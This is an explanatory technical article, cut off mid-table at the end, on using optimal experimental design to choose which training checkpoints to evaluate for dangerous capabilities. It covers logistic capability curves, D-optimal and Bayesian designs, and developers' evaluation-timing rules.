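# Choosing which training checkpoints to evaluate under a fixed budget: optimal experimental design for capability growth curves

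## Why can't every training checkpoint be tested for dangerous capabilities?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. At each training step, the computer predicts every next token (a word fragment) in a batch of text, combines the errors into a single number called the loss, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times. Engineers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, mainly so that they can restart after a hardware failure. Each checkpoint is a complete working model from an earlier moment in training, and the developer can test it at any later time.

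During training, a model may gain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided. Tests for these abilities cost so much that developers can test only a few checkpoints. Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing where to take a limited number of measurements so that they determine a curve as closely as possible. Its most common criterion, D-optimality, minimizes the joint uncertainty about the curve's parameters. Whether the method can help a developer choose checkpoints depends on the shape of the capability growth curve and the cost of a test.

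### Training compute and the capability curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a training run has used so far. A common approximation for ordinary language models is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters would then use about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP over ten trillion tokens. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The drafters of the EU's safety rules wrote, in a statement among artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face the obligations that follow.

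If the batch size stays fixed, compute grows in proportion to the number of training steps. Capability usually grows more slowly. Over at least some range, a score tends to change by a similar amount each time compute doubles, so researchers plot scores against the logarithm of compute. Checkpoints saved at equal intervals are unevenly spaced on that axis. If engineers save 100 of them, fifty fall in the final doubling of compute, and only ten cover the first tenth of the run. A tester who evaluates every tenth checkpoint runs five of the ten tests in the final doubling and none before the run is a tenth complete.

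A capability curve plots the score on one test against log training compute or training step. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it starts near 25%, the score expected from random guessing. It may stay there for a long while, then climb, then flatten as the model runs out of questions it can learn to answer. A logistic curve has this S shape and is defined by four numbers: the floor, the ceiling, the midpoint and the slope. Sparse testing is attractive because estimating four numbers does not require testing a hundred checkpoints.

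This is appealing only if the curve really has such a shape. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic safety assessment by the company that makes the Claude models, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". The scores would not show a jump between two tested checkpoints until after it had happened.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation involves

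Testing a checkpoint for dangerous capabilities takes more work than measuring its loss. Training loss is already computed at every step, and loss on held-out text, which the model has not trained on, takes one pass through that text.

The cheapest tests are questions with known answers that a program can mark. Agent tasks cost more. The model gets a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through many turns until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit. Some of these tasks are long. One of Anthropic's autonomy benchmarks consisted of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

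Before test results can count as evidence, testers have to draw out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, required testers to assume that an attacker might steal the weights or talk the model out of its refusals. They therefore had to test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add through expert prompting, further fine-tuning, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that helps it plan and use tools. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and seldom refuse. A checkpoint from the middle of a training run has had none of this, so each extra checkpoint they test needs its own elicitation.

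Developers can easily do this badly even when they run few tests. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, including asking the model to reason step by step and sampling several answers to keep the best.

Public figures on the resources needed for testing are scarce, but the first version of Anthropic's policy specified 1% of compute for elicitation, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If this means 1% of training compute, testing a hundred checkpoints would use as much compute as the training run itself. Anthropic later replaced the figure with a looser rule that the effort should match what an adversary would plausibly spend, so 1% indicates only the rough scale. Staff time is probably the tighter limit. Version 2.2 of the policy allowed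 about a month for a full round of testing and the decision that followed it.

For some risks, a month is far too short for adequate testing. Explaining its change of policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. Those tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but reported that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. When every recent model passes a quick test, scores on that test have reached the flat top of their curve, so running it on more checkpoints adds almost no information.

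### Dense loss, sparse scores

A small academic project, unrelated to dangerous capabilities, illustrates the trade-off. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by searching the web. They compared several ways of trimming wasted steps from the example transcripts to see whether this would produce a better and more efficient agent. Each training run lasted 1,396 steps.

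They set aside a tenth of the transcripts and logged the loss on them about every 200 steps. Measuring accuracy, however, required running the full agent loop on 1,101 questions from four benchmarks, with up to 128 rounds of searching and reading per question and a second language model to mark the answers. Their token counts imply roughly 16 million tokens of transcript per checkpoint for one of the trimmed systems. The budget allowed accuracy tests on four checkpoints for each of the systems in the table below and one for each of the two fine-tuned baselines.

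| Training step | Held-out loss (leaf pruning) | Accuracy, leaf pruning | Accuracy, strict merging | Accuracy, relaxed merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.6445 | 47.91% | 47.73% | 46.57% |
| 400 | 0.6494 | – | – | – |
| 600 | 0.6440 | 50.04% | 47.68% | 46.90% |
| 800 | 0.6952 | 46.45% | 47.89% | 47.22% |
| 1000 | 0.6897 | – | – | – |
| 1200 | 0.7436 | – | – | – |
| 1350 | 0.7435 | – | – | – |
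| 1396 | – | 45.11% | 48.10% | 47.55% |

In all three systems, loss reached its minimum at step 600 and then rose. Accuracy in the leaf-pruned system, which was trained on transcripts with the dead-end searches removed, peaked at step 600 and then fell by almost five points. Accuracy in the two systems trained on merged transcripts rose slowly until the end of the run. Chen and colleagues concluded that selecting by loss would have given the wrong checkpoint for the merged systems, and that people training on such data should select checkpoints by task accuracy.

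That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. With this many questions, each average in the table has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the merged systems gained only 0.4 and 0.65 points between step 600 and the end, so those gains could be chance. The leaf-pruned system's five-point fall is less likely to be chance, at roughly two and a half standard errors, and it is enough to show that three systems with nearly identical loss curves can have different score curves.

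The choice of steps mattered too. If the team had skipped step 600 and tested only at 200, 800 and 1,396, the leaf-pruned system would have appeared to decline steadily, and the team would have missed its best checkpoint. Nobody measured accuracy between steps 800 and 1,396, which is more than two-fifths of the run. A frontier developer has far more money than a university group, but it also has much more demanding tests and many more checkpoints.

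### How safety frameworks set the timing of tests

Developers have been choosing which checkpoints to test for several years, mostly by rule of thumb. Anthropic's policy is the most useful record of this because the company has published both its rules and its reasons. The first version, from September 2023, called for evaluations at least every three months. The October 2024 version required a full assessment whenever a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last model fully assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Version 2.2 kept this rule.

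Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more arithmetic. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase as the gain in performance on relevant tasks that would come from training the baseline model with K times the compute. The company planned to track effective compute during pretraining, using automated tests in areas such as coding and science. The rule therefore had two stages, a light screen that could run often and a resource-intensive assessment that the screen triggered.

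A developer that started with an assessment at 10^24 effective FLOP would hold the next ones at 4 × 10^24, 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25, or three further assessments within a hundredfold increase. These fourfold increases are equal steps on a logarithmic axis, so this is a uniform design in log compute, a sensible default when nothing is known about where the curve will bend. The policy also allowed exceptions. If a model scored just below a danger threshold, the officer in charge could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. The next test would then come sooner, near the threshold, where testing mattered most.

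Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, citing workload. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly and developing better methods. One round had finished three days late because the testers were still improving their elicitation, and Anthropic preferred a longer interval to rushed work. It set the six months in calendar time because nobody had a metric for the effect of prompting and fine-tuning improvements. These reasons are reasonable, but they concern staffing and don't include an estimate of how much a capability could grow between two tests.

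The first version did have something closer to such an estimate, a sixfold safety buffer. If a model that passes today would need at least six times its current effective compute to reach the danger threshold, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase, the model will still be at least a factor of 1.5 below the threshold when that test begins. To establish that the buffer is sixfold, the tester has to convert a score into a distance along the compute axis, which requires a capability curve with known uncertainty. Anthropic reported in 2024 that its techniques could not predict the buffer confidently, that it had relied on rough predictions, and that quantitative ones might become necessary later. Version 2.2 asked only for informal forecasts of how a model would score in the next round of testing.

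Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February 2026, dropped the compute multiple. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The July revision, version 3.4, keeps that interval and lets each report describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These requirements apply to models in use and don't cover a half-trained checkpoint that nobody has deployed, so the current policy has no fixed schedule for testing within a training run.

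Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that Google introduced tracked tiers in September 2026 below its existing red lines for weapons-related capabilities and misalignment. Each new tier adds a threshold, and someone has to detect when a model crosses it.

The European Commission released the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. The obligations it covers took effect in August 2025, with enforcement a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that evaluation should continue throughout a model's life. According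 to the law firm Kennedys, they carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points and reassess their whole framework at least every 12 months.

Developers set the trigger points themselves. A framework document from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides for specific trigger points during development and deployment, some for light tests and some for full ones, along with an estimate of when the model may reach higher tiers of risk. Neither version 2.2 nor 3.4 of Anthropic's policy bases its testing interval on a model of how capabilities grow or how noisy the scores are, and a company that signs the Code still has to find its own reason for testing at one point in training and not another.

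### Which k of the N checkpoints?

A developer has N saved checkpoints and an evaluation budget for k full tests, with k much smaller than N, and must choose which k checkpoints to test. With 100 checkpoints and five tests, there are 75,287,520 possible choices. Many are nearly equivalent, and some are plainly bad, such as five adjacent checkpoints at the end of the run. The developer can also divide the budget unevenly, putting more questions or expert hours into one checkpoint than another. In statistics, a design is the set of chosen points together with the share of the budget that each one gets.

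The number of checkpoints, N, is also partly a choice. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes per copy, not counting the extra data needed to resume training. Engineers delete old checkpoints to save space, which makes it impossible to test them later.

Testing is also more constrained while the run is still going. The tester can evaluate any checkpoint that still exists but not future ones, and so has to choose the next test without having seen the part of the curve that matters most. Results also arrive late. Suppose a run lasts three months at constant speed and a full evaluation takes one month. A test of the checkpoint saved at the end of the first month finishes at the end of the second, when the run has used twice as much compute and the tested checkpoint no longer represents the model in training.

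An evaluation result obtained during training can stop the run. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided for this when a model needed stricter security than the company could yet supply. Anthropic would compare any model in pretraining with that model, and would pause training if the new model's capabilities were comparable or greater. Outsiders may become able to observe such decisions as they happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access like that of employees.

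In a retrospective study, the training run is over and every checkpoint the engineers kept is available at once. The tester can evaluate them in any order, look at the first few scores, and then test more checkpoints where the curve seems to bend. The results are not urgent and come too late to stop that run, so they are mainly useful to a safety team for the next one. A schedule for testing checkpoints during training has to start from a guess about when a capability will begin to improve and how steeply, and the checkpoints of an earlier, smaller model are one of the few sources for that guess.

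## How does optimal design choose when to measure a growth curve?

Suppose a developer has a good guess at a capability curve and wants to test the checkpoints that will let them estimate it most precisely. The developer first calculates how much the expected score at each checkpoint would change if each parameter of the curve were slightly different. If changing a parameter would barely affect the score at a checkpoint, even a very careful test there would provide little information about that parameter. The developer then adds up these sensitivities over a proposed set of checkpoints, allowing for noise, and searches for the set with the largest total. Because the total is a matrix rather than a single number, the method also needs a rule for deciding which of two matrices is larger.

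### The logistic curve and its gradient

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that one unit of x is a tenfold increase. The four-parameter logistic curve is

score(x) = A + (B − A) × P, where P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and z = s(x − m).

Here A is the floor, B the ceiling, m the midpoint, s the slope, z the distance from the midpoint in logits, and P the share of the rise that the model has completed. P is 50% at the midpoint, 73% one logit above it, 88% at two logits and 95% at three. At the same distances below the midpoint, these are the percentages of the rise that remain.

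The gradient is the list of four derivatives, one for each parameter:

- floor: 1 − P
- ceiling: P
- midpoint: −s(B − A) × P(1 − P)
- slope: (B − A)(x − m) × P(1 − P)

The floor affects scores mainly at the low end of the curve, and the ceiling mainly at the high end. Moving the midpoint changes scores most at the midpoint itself, where P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of 0.25. Six logits away, the product is 0.0025, so a test there gives almost no information about where the rise took place. The slope has no effect at the midpoint, because curves of every slope pass through the same central point. Its effect peaks about 1.5 logits to either side.

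### The information matrix and the confidence region

Write f(x) for the column of four derivatives at x, and v(x) for the noise variance of one measurement there. The product f(x)f(x)ᵀ is a four-by-four matrix whose entries are all the pairwise products of the derivatives. For a design that gives a share w₁ of the measurements to x₁, a share w₂ to x₂ and so on, the Fisher information matrix is

M = w₁ f(x₁)f(x₁)ᵀ/v(x₁) + w₂ f(x₂)f(x₂)ᵀ/v(x₂) + …

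With N measurements in total, the covariance matrix of the estimates is approximately the inverse of N × M. This formula is exact for straight-line models and becomes more accurate with more data for curved ones.

A larger determinant of M means a smaller joint confidence region, which is the ellipsoid of parameter values around the best estimate that fit the data acceptably well. The ellipsoid's half-width along each principal axis is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the matching eigenvalue of M. Its volume is proportional to the product of the half-widths, and the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. The volume is therefore proportional to 1/√(det M), so quadrupling the determinant halves it.

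### D, V and c

A D-optimal design maximizes det M. Its choice of checkpoints doesn't depend on the units of the parameters, so it is the same whether the slope is in logits per doubling or per tenfold increase. The choice can depend on units under the A-criterion, which minimizes the unweighted sum of the variances and so adds squared score points to squared logits.

A V-optimal design, also called I-optimal, minimizes the average of f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x) over a chosen region. That expression is proportional to the variance of the fitted score at x, so this criterion suits someone who wants to read scores off the curve rather than estimate its parameters.

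A c-optimal design minimizes cᵀM⁻¹c, the variance of one chosen quantity, where c is the gradient of that quantity with respect to the parameters. A safety team might choose m + (1/s) × ln[(τ − A)/(B − τ)], the compute at which the score crosses a threshold τ. If only the midpoint matters, and the test is a set of right-or-wrong questions with a known floor of 0 and ceiling of 1, the c-optimal design puts the whole budget at the midpoint, so the slope can't be estimated.

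The criteria can lead to different results. In *Optimal Sampling Regimes for Estimating Population Dynamics*, Atanga, Boone and colleagues (2021) simulated an animal population that grows along a logistic curve over a hundred days, with a budget of ten sampling days. When an algorithm picked the days one at a time, the A- and I-optimal schedules recovered the curve, but the D-optimal schedule missed the carrying capacity, the curve's ceiling. All three criteria worked when the algorithm could choose the ten days together, so the D-optimal schedule's failure was partly due to picking days one at a time.

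Statisticians compare two designs under the D criterion by taking the ratio of their determinants and raising it to the power 1/p, where p is the number of parameters. This gives the D-efficiency. They use the power 1/p because doubling the number of measurements multiplies the determinant by 2^p, so a design with a D-efficiency of 50% needs twice as many measurements to match the optimal one.

### Two points when the floor and ceiling are known

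The simplest useful case is a test of independent right-or-wrong questions that can't be answered correctly by guessing and that a strong enough model will answer perfectly. The floor is then 0, the ceiling is 1, and only the midpoint and slope are unknown. The noise is binomial, so one question has variance P(1 − P), which is largest at the midpoint and shrinks towards either end.

Write g for P(1 − P). After division by the standard deviation √g, the two derivatives that remain are −s√g and (z/s)√g. For a design with a share w of the questions at z₁ and the rest at z₂, the determinant works out as

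det M = w(1 − w) × g₁g₂ × (z₂ − z₁)².

The weights enter only through w(1 − w), which is largest at w = 1/2, so each checkpoint gets the same number of questions. Moving the points apart increases (z₂ − z₁)², which makes the slope estimate more precise. But it also lowers g₁ and g₂, because questions that a model nearly always fails or nearly always passes give little information.

To find the balance, take the logarithm of the determinant and set its derivatives to zero. The derivative of ln g with respect to z is 1 − 2P, which gives two equations:

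(1 − 2P₁) − 2/(z₂ − z₁) = 0 and (1 − 2P₂) + 2/(z₂ − z₁) = 0.

Adding the two equations gives P₁ + P₂ = 1, so the points lie symmetrically at −z and +z. Substituting z₂ − z₁ = 2z into the second equation gives z(2P − 1) = 1. Solving this numerically gives z ≈ 1.543, where P is 82.4%. The best two checkpoints are therefore those that score about 18% and 82%.

This shows that the pair is the best two-point design. Yang and Stufken (2009) proved in *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* that three or four points can't do better for the logistic curve. For any design on a range symmetric about the midpoint, some design with just two symmetric points is at least as good, and this holds for all the usual criteria.

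### The equivalence theorem

There is also a way to check a single proposed design without comparing it with every alternative. For a design with information matrix M, define

d(x) = f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x) / v(x).

Here d(x) is the variance of the fitted score at x, divided by the noise variance of a single measurement there and multiplied by the number of measurements. The weighted average of d(x) over the design's points always equals p, the number of parameters, so the maximum of d(x) over the whole range can't be below p. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a design is D-optimal exactly when this maximum equals p. The design with the smallest confidence region therefore also has the smallest maximum d(x).

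The two-point design above passes this check. Here p is 2, and d(x) equals 2 at the two chosen points, dips to 1.72 midway between them, and falls outside them, so it never exceeds 2. When a design fails, one more measurement is most useful where d(x) is highest.

### Four points when nothing is known

Suppose all four parameters are unknown and test scores have the same Gaussian noise at every level. Estimating the parameters then requires at least four checkpoints. Freise, Gaffke and Schwabe (2023), in *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design*, show why the weights must be equal when a design has exactly as many points as parameters. The determinant of the information matrix factors into the product of the weights and the squared determinant of the gradients, and the product of weights that sum to one is largest when they are equal. A four-point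 design therefore gives each checkpoint a quarter of the budget, leaving only the positions to be found.

At the far low end of a wide range, the gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0), because the score there depends on the floor and nothing else. At the far high end it is (0, 1, 0, 0). Placing a test at each end takes care of the floor and ceiling, and the four-by-four determinant then collapses to a two-by-two one for the two inner points. Apart from constants, it is

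g₁ × g₂ × (z₂ − z₁).

Squaring this gives the quantity to maximize, which resembles the earlier one but gives g more weight relative to distance. Taking logarithms and differentiating as before again gives symmetric points, now with z(2P − 1) = 1/2, so z = 1.044 and P is 74%. The best four checkpoints are the two ends of the range and the points where the curve has completed about 26% and 74% of its rise.

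In a Temple University dissertation, *Designs for Testing Lack of Fit for a Class of Sigmoid Curve*, Su (2013) reports the same inner points, at 26.05% and 73.96%. Su also found that they stay the same when only the midpoint and slope are unknown, provided the noise is constant. So the difference between 1.54 and 1.04 logits comes from the noise. Binomial scores are more precise near the floor and ceiling, so it is worth testing further from the midpoint.

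### An example run

Suppose a training run goes from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, and its growth curve has a midpoint at 10^24.5 FLOP and a slope of 4 logits per tenfold increase in compute. The run starts and ends six logits from the midpoint, so the model has completed 0.2% of its rise at the start and 99.8% at the end.

The two inner checkpoints are each 1.044 logits, or 0.26 units of x, from the midpoint, at about 1.7 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This distance assumes the ends are infinitely far away. With the real ends, the exact optimum is 1.03 logits, too small a change to matter. With binomial noise and a known floor and ceiling, the two best checkpoints would be at 1.3 × 10^24 and 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

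The table compares this design with some others, assuming equal Gaussian noise and four unknown parameters. Efficiency is per test, so schedules with different numbers of tests can be compared.

| Schedule | Compute at each test (10^24 FLOP) | Share of the rise completed | D-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 0.1, 1.7, 5.8, 100 | 0%, 26%, 74%, 100% | 100% |
| D-optimal plus the midpoint | 0.1, 1.7, 3.2, 5.8, 100 | 0%, 26%, 50%, 74%, 100% | 94% |
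| Four, even in log compute | 0.1, 1, 10, 100 | 0%, 12%, 88%, 100% | 74% |
| The same plus the midpoint | 0.1, 1, 3.2, 10, 100 | 0%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 100% | 89% |
| Six, even in log compute | 0.1, 0.4, 1.6, 6.3, 25, 100 | 0%, 3%, 23%, 77%, 97%, 100% | 87% |
| Four, even in training tokens | 0.1, 33.4, 66.7, 100 | 0%, 98.4%, 99.5%, 99.8% | 2% |

Four tests spaced evenly in log compute keep about three-quarters of the available information. The rest is lost because of a gap in the middle, which can be found with the equivalence theorem. Under an optimal design, d(x) never exceeds 4, but here it reaches 15.7 at the midpoint. Adding one test there raises the efficiency from 74% to 89%.

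The six-test schedule has roughly fourfold steps, like the rule that Anthropic used until 2026. It is 87% efficient on this curve, partly because two of its tests happen to fall at 23% and 77% of the rise. Shifting the same grid by half a step puts five tests inside the run, one of them at the midpoint, and lowers the efficiency to about 75%. Fourfold steps are still a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know where the curve bends, because other schedules could be much less efficient.

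Spacing the tests evenly in training tokens is very inefficient. The second test comes a third of the way through the run, at 3.34 × 10^25 FLOP. By then the model has completed 98.4% of its rise, so three of the four tests fall on the plateau. Apart from constants, the determinant of the gradients is 0.0000288, against 0.0734 for the optimal design, a ratio of 0.00039. Squaring that gives the ratio of the information determinants, and the fourth root of the result is the efficiency, 0.0198, or about 2%. With even spacing, a tester would need about fifty times as many measurements to shrink the confidence region to the same volume.

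That figure may overstate the schedule's quality, because D-efficiency averages over all four parameters. On a benchmark where scores rise from 25% to 100%, with a standard error of two points per score, the D-optimal design estimates the midpoint with a standard error of 0.035 units of x, or about 8% in compute. Four tests spaced evenly in log compute give 0.065 units, or 16%. For four tests spaced evenly in tokens, the formula gives about 15 units, or fifteen orders of magnitude. That number isn't meaningful literally, but it does mean that the scores contain practically no information about when the capability arose.

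Which checkpoints engineers save matters for the same reason. If they save 100 at equal intervals in this run, the first comes at 10^24 FLOP, when the model has already completed 12% of its rise. The best four of these are the first, third, eighth and hundredth, and their D-efficiency is only about 65% because no saved checkpoint covers the low end of the curve.

### Why there are so few points, and what that costs

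With a budget for twenty tests, an optimal design might put five on each of four checkpoints instead of spreading them along the curve. People new to these designs often find this strange because it seems wasteful.

The information matrix for p parameters has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries, and Carathéodory's theorem implies that no optimal design needs more points than that. The limit is ten for four parameters, but many curves need far fewer points than the limit. Li and Majumdar (2008), in *D-optimal designs for logistic models with three and four parameters*, found D-optimal designs for the logistic curve that have as many points as parameters. Yang (2009), in *On the de la Garza Phenomenon*, extended this to every criterion based on the information matrix. He proved that for any design on a four-parameter logistic curve with constant Gaussian noise, there is a four-point design that is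 at least as informative about every parameter and every combination of parameters.

So if the curve really is logistic, spreading the tests over more points gains nothing, and extra budget should go to repeating the same four. This rule can be slightly off when the number of tests must be a whole number. Su's best design for exactly five trials uses five distinct points, at 0%, 24%, 63%, 80% and 100% of the rise, but its determinant is less than 1% higher than that of a design that repeats one of the four points.

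The design assumes that the curve is logistic, but scores at four checkpoints can't test that assumption. A curve with four free parameters can generally pass through any four rising scores in a roughly logistic pattern, so the fit leaves no residual to inspect. Suppose a capability climbs to 26% of its final level, stays there while compute triples, and then jumps to 74% in a single step. At the four D-optimal checkpoints, it would produce the same scores as a smooth logistic curve. The tester would get a perfect fit and report a small confidence region for the midpoint of a smooth rise that never happened. Repeating the tests wouldn't help, because repeats measure the noise at those four checkpoints, not the scores between them.

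Su's dissertation addresses this weakness. Adding at least one distinct point fixes it but reduces precision, so Su compared several choices for the logistic, probit and Gompertz curves. Su recommended keeping the optimal points and adding one at either 50% of the rise or the average of the others. For the four-parameter logistic, both options give the midpoint. Su reports that the resulting design is 93% as efficient as the best five-trial design. That figure is a plain ratio of determinants, and taking the usual fourth root gives 98%. Measured per test against the four-point optimum, as in the table above, the design loses about 6%.

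A fifth checkpoint at the midpoint seems well worth adding for a developer, because it gives one chance to detect that the assumed curve has the wrong shape, and little is lost if the shape was right. It is still a weak check. It would catch the pause and jump described above, since the score at the midpoint would be far from the fitted 50%, but it could easily miss an irregularity near the floor, where an early warning would be most useful.

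### Where the method came from

According to Cochran's (1972) review, *Experiments for Non-Linear Functions*, Ronald Fisher solved the first design problem of this kind in 1922. Fisher wanted to estimate the density of tiny organisms in a liquid when the laboratory could only tell whether a sample contained any. He showed that the best dilution leaves about 20% of samples sterile. As with test questions, a dilution provides little information if nearly every sample gives the same result.

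Cochran credits a 1959 paper by Box and Lucas with prompting intensive work on curves with several parameters. They proposed using initial guesses at the parameters to choose the points that maximize the determinant, with as many trials as parameters. In one of their examples, exponential decay, θ₁e^(−θ₂t), one measurement belongs at the earliest possible time and the other 1/θ₂ later, when the quantity has fallen to 37% of its first value. Box and Lucas recognized that their designs left no way to test the model's fit and no protection against poor guesses. They suggested adding points where the experimenter most doubted the model, or planning for a more general curve with one or two extra parameters and testing whether those were needed. Thirteen years later, Cochran knew of no experiment planned from the start with a test of fit as one of its aims.

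In 1960, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved the equivalence theorem for models that are linear in their parameters. It also applies to nonlinear curves once the parameters have guessed values, because the curve's gradient with respect to the parameters then replaces the linear model's terms. Freise and colleagues use it this way to confirm that Box and Lucas's two points for exponential decay are the best of all designs, not just the best pair.

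Statisticians have since worked out D-optimal designs for most of the growth curves in common use. *D-optimal designs for the Mitscherlich non-linear regression function* (Heidari, Manju and colleagues, 2021) surveys much of this work, including designs for a five-parameter logistic curve whose rise can be lopsided. The Mitscherlich curve is a constant plus a power of x, and researchers often fit a falling curve of the same family to training loss as a function of compute. The table gives some results for Gaussian noise of constant variance and a measurement range wide enough that its limits don't interfere with the inner points.

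| Curve | Unknown parameters | D-optimal points |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay, θ₁e^(−θ₂t) | 2 | The start, and the time when 37% remains |
| Michaelis–Menten, θ₁x/(θ₂ + x) | 2 | The top of the range, and the point with half the response found there |
| Mitscherlich, β₁ + β₂x^β₃ | 3 | Both ends of the range and one point between them |
| Logistic | 4 | Both ends, and 26% and 74% of the rise |
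| Probit | 4 | Both ends, and 24% and 76% of the rise |
| Gompertz | 4 | Both ends, and 19% and 70% of the rise |

The last three curves are all S-shaped. The probit curve follows the normal distribution and is hard to tell from the logistic by eye, while the Gompertz curve, which biologists use for tumour growth, rises quickly and levels off slowly. The inner points for the three curves differ by at most seven percentage points, so a developer who doesn't know which shape a capability will follow can choose nearly the same checkpoints for all three. Yang's proof also covers several related curves from pharmacology, which likewise need no more points than they have parameters.

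These positions are all shares of the curve's rise, so a developer has to convert them into amounts of compute before testing begins. The conversion requires the curve's midpoint and slope, which the tests are meant to estimate. Statisticians call such designs *locally* optimal because they depend on the values of the parameters being estimated. Cochran illustrated the problem with a statistician who promises an experimenter the best possible experiment for estimating a parameter if the experimenter first supplies its value. An experimenter who could do that would not need the statistician.

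## How can measurement points be chosen before the curve is known?

A locally optimal design requires the tester to guess the curve's midpoint and slope, then test at the checkpoints that would be best if the guess were right. Chaloner and Larntz (1989), in *Optimal Bayesian design applied to logistic regression experiments*, warned that such a design may be inefficient even when the true values are close to the guess. The loss of efficiency depends on the size of the error in logits.

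### What a wrong guess costs

Take the example run again, with a slope of 4 logits per tenfold increase in compute and a test with a known floor of 0 and ceiling of 1. The tester guesses a midpoint of 10^24.5 FLOP and so tests at 1.3 × 10^24 and 7.7 × 10^24, which are 1.543 logits to either side of it. Suppose the capability in fact arrives 3 logits earlier. Three logits are 0.75 units of x, or a factor of 5.6 in compute, so the true midpoint is 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Measured from there, the two tests fall at

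z₁ = 3 − 1.543 = 1.457 and z₂ = 3 + 1.543 = 4.543,

where the model scores 81% and 99%.

The weights and the distance between the points are the same as before, so the determinant changes only through g₁ and g₂, the values of P(1 − P) at the two tests. With a correct guess, both equal 0.1451 and their product is 0.0210. Here they are 0.1533 and 0.0104, and their product is 0.0016. The ratio of the two products is 0.076. Because there are two parameters, the efficiency is the square root of this ratio, 0.275. The design keeps about 28% of the available information, so the tester would need 3.6 times as many questions to make up for the bad guess. Nearly all of the loss comes from the second test, where the model gets almost everything right. If the capability appears 3 logits later than guessed, the scores are 1% and 19% and the efficiency is the same.

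Small errors in the assumed midpoint reduce the design's efficiency only a little. Efficiency is 86% when the midpoint is off by 1 logit (a factor of 1.8 in compute), 56% at 2 logits, and 12% at 4 logits (a factor of ten). The four-point design for Gaussian noise is no more robust, since a 3-logit error reduces its efficiency to about 25%.

Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, also calculated the efficiency when the midpoint is right but the slope is wrong. If the guessed slope is half the true one, the tests are twice as far apart as they should be and the efficiency is 58%. If it is double, the tests are too close together and the efficiency is 75%. When the guess is a quarter of the true slope or four times it, the figures are 6% and 42%, so guessing steep seems safer if the midpoint is known. When the midpoint is also off by 3 logits, doubling the guessed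 slope lowers the efficiency from 28% to 15%, while halving it raises the efficiency to 33%, because one of the widely spaced tests falls near the rise. A tester who is unsure of the midpoint therefore has a reason to spread the tests out, and the remedies below differ in how far they spread them.

### Averaging over a prior

A Bayesian design replaces the single guess with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible midpoints and slopes. Write ξ for the design, θ for the parameters and π(θ) for the prior. A Bayesian D-optimal design maximizes

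∫ log det M(ξ, θ) π(θ) dθ,

the average log determinant over all the curves the tester considers possible. In practice, a computer draws a large number of curves from the prior, calculates the log determinant for each and searches for the design with the highest average. Atkinson and Woods note that some statisticians call such designs pseudo-Bayesian, because the prior only helps to choose the points and the tester can analyse the scores in any way afterwards. The equivalence theorem still works as a check, with d(x) averaged over the prior.

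They also describe a shortcut called the cluster design. It samples curves from the prior, finds the locally optimal points for each curve, groups those points, and puts an equal share of the budget at the centre of each group.

The table shows the effect of spreading out the measurement points on the example run. The first design is the local one. The second puts a third of the questions at each of 0.56, 3.2 and 18 × 10^24 FLOP, and the third puts a quarter at each of 0.24, 1.3, 7.5 and 42 × 10^24. In the second and third designs, neighbouring points are 3 logits apart and the points are centred on the guessed midpoint. Neither of these two designs is exactly optimal for any prior, but they are close enough to show the trade-off.

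| Error in the guessed midpoint | Factor in compute | Two points (local) | Three points | Four points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 78% | 67% |
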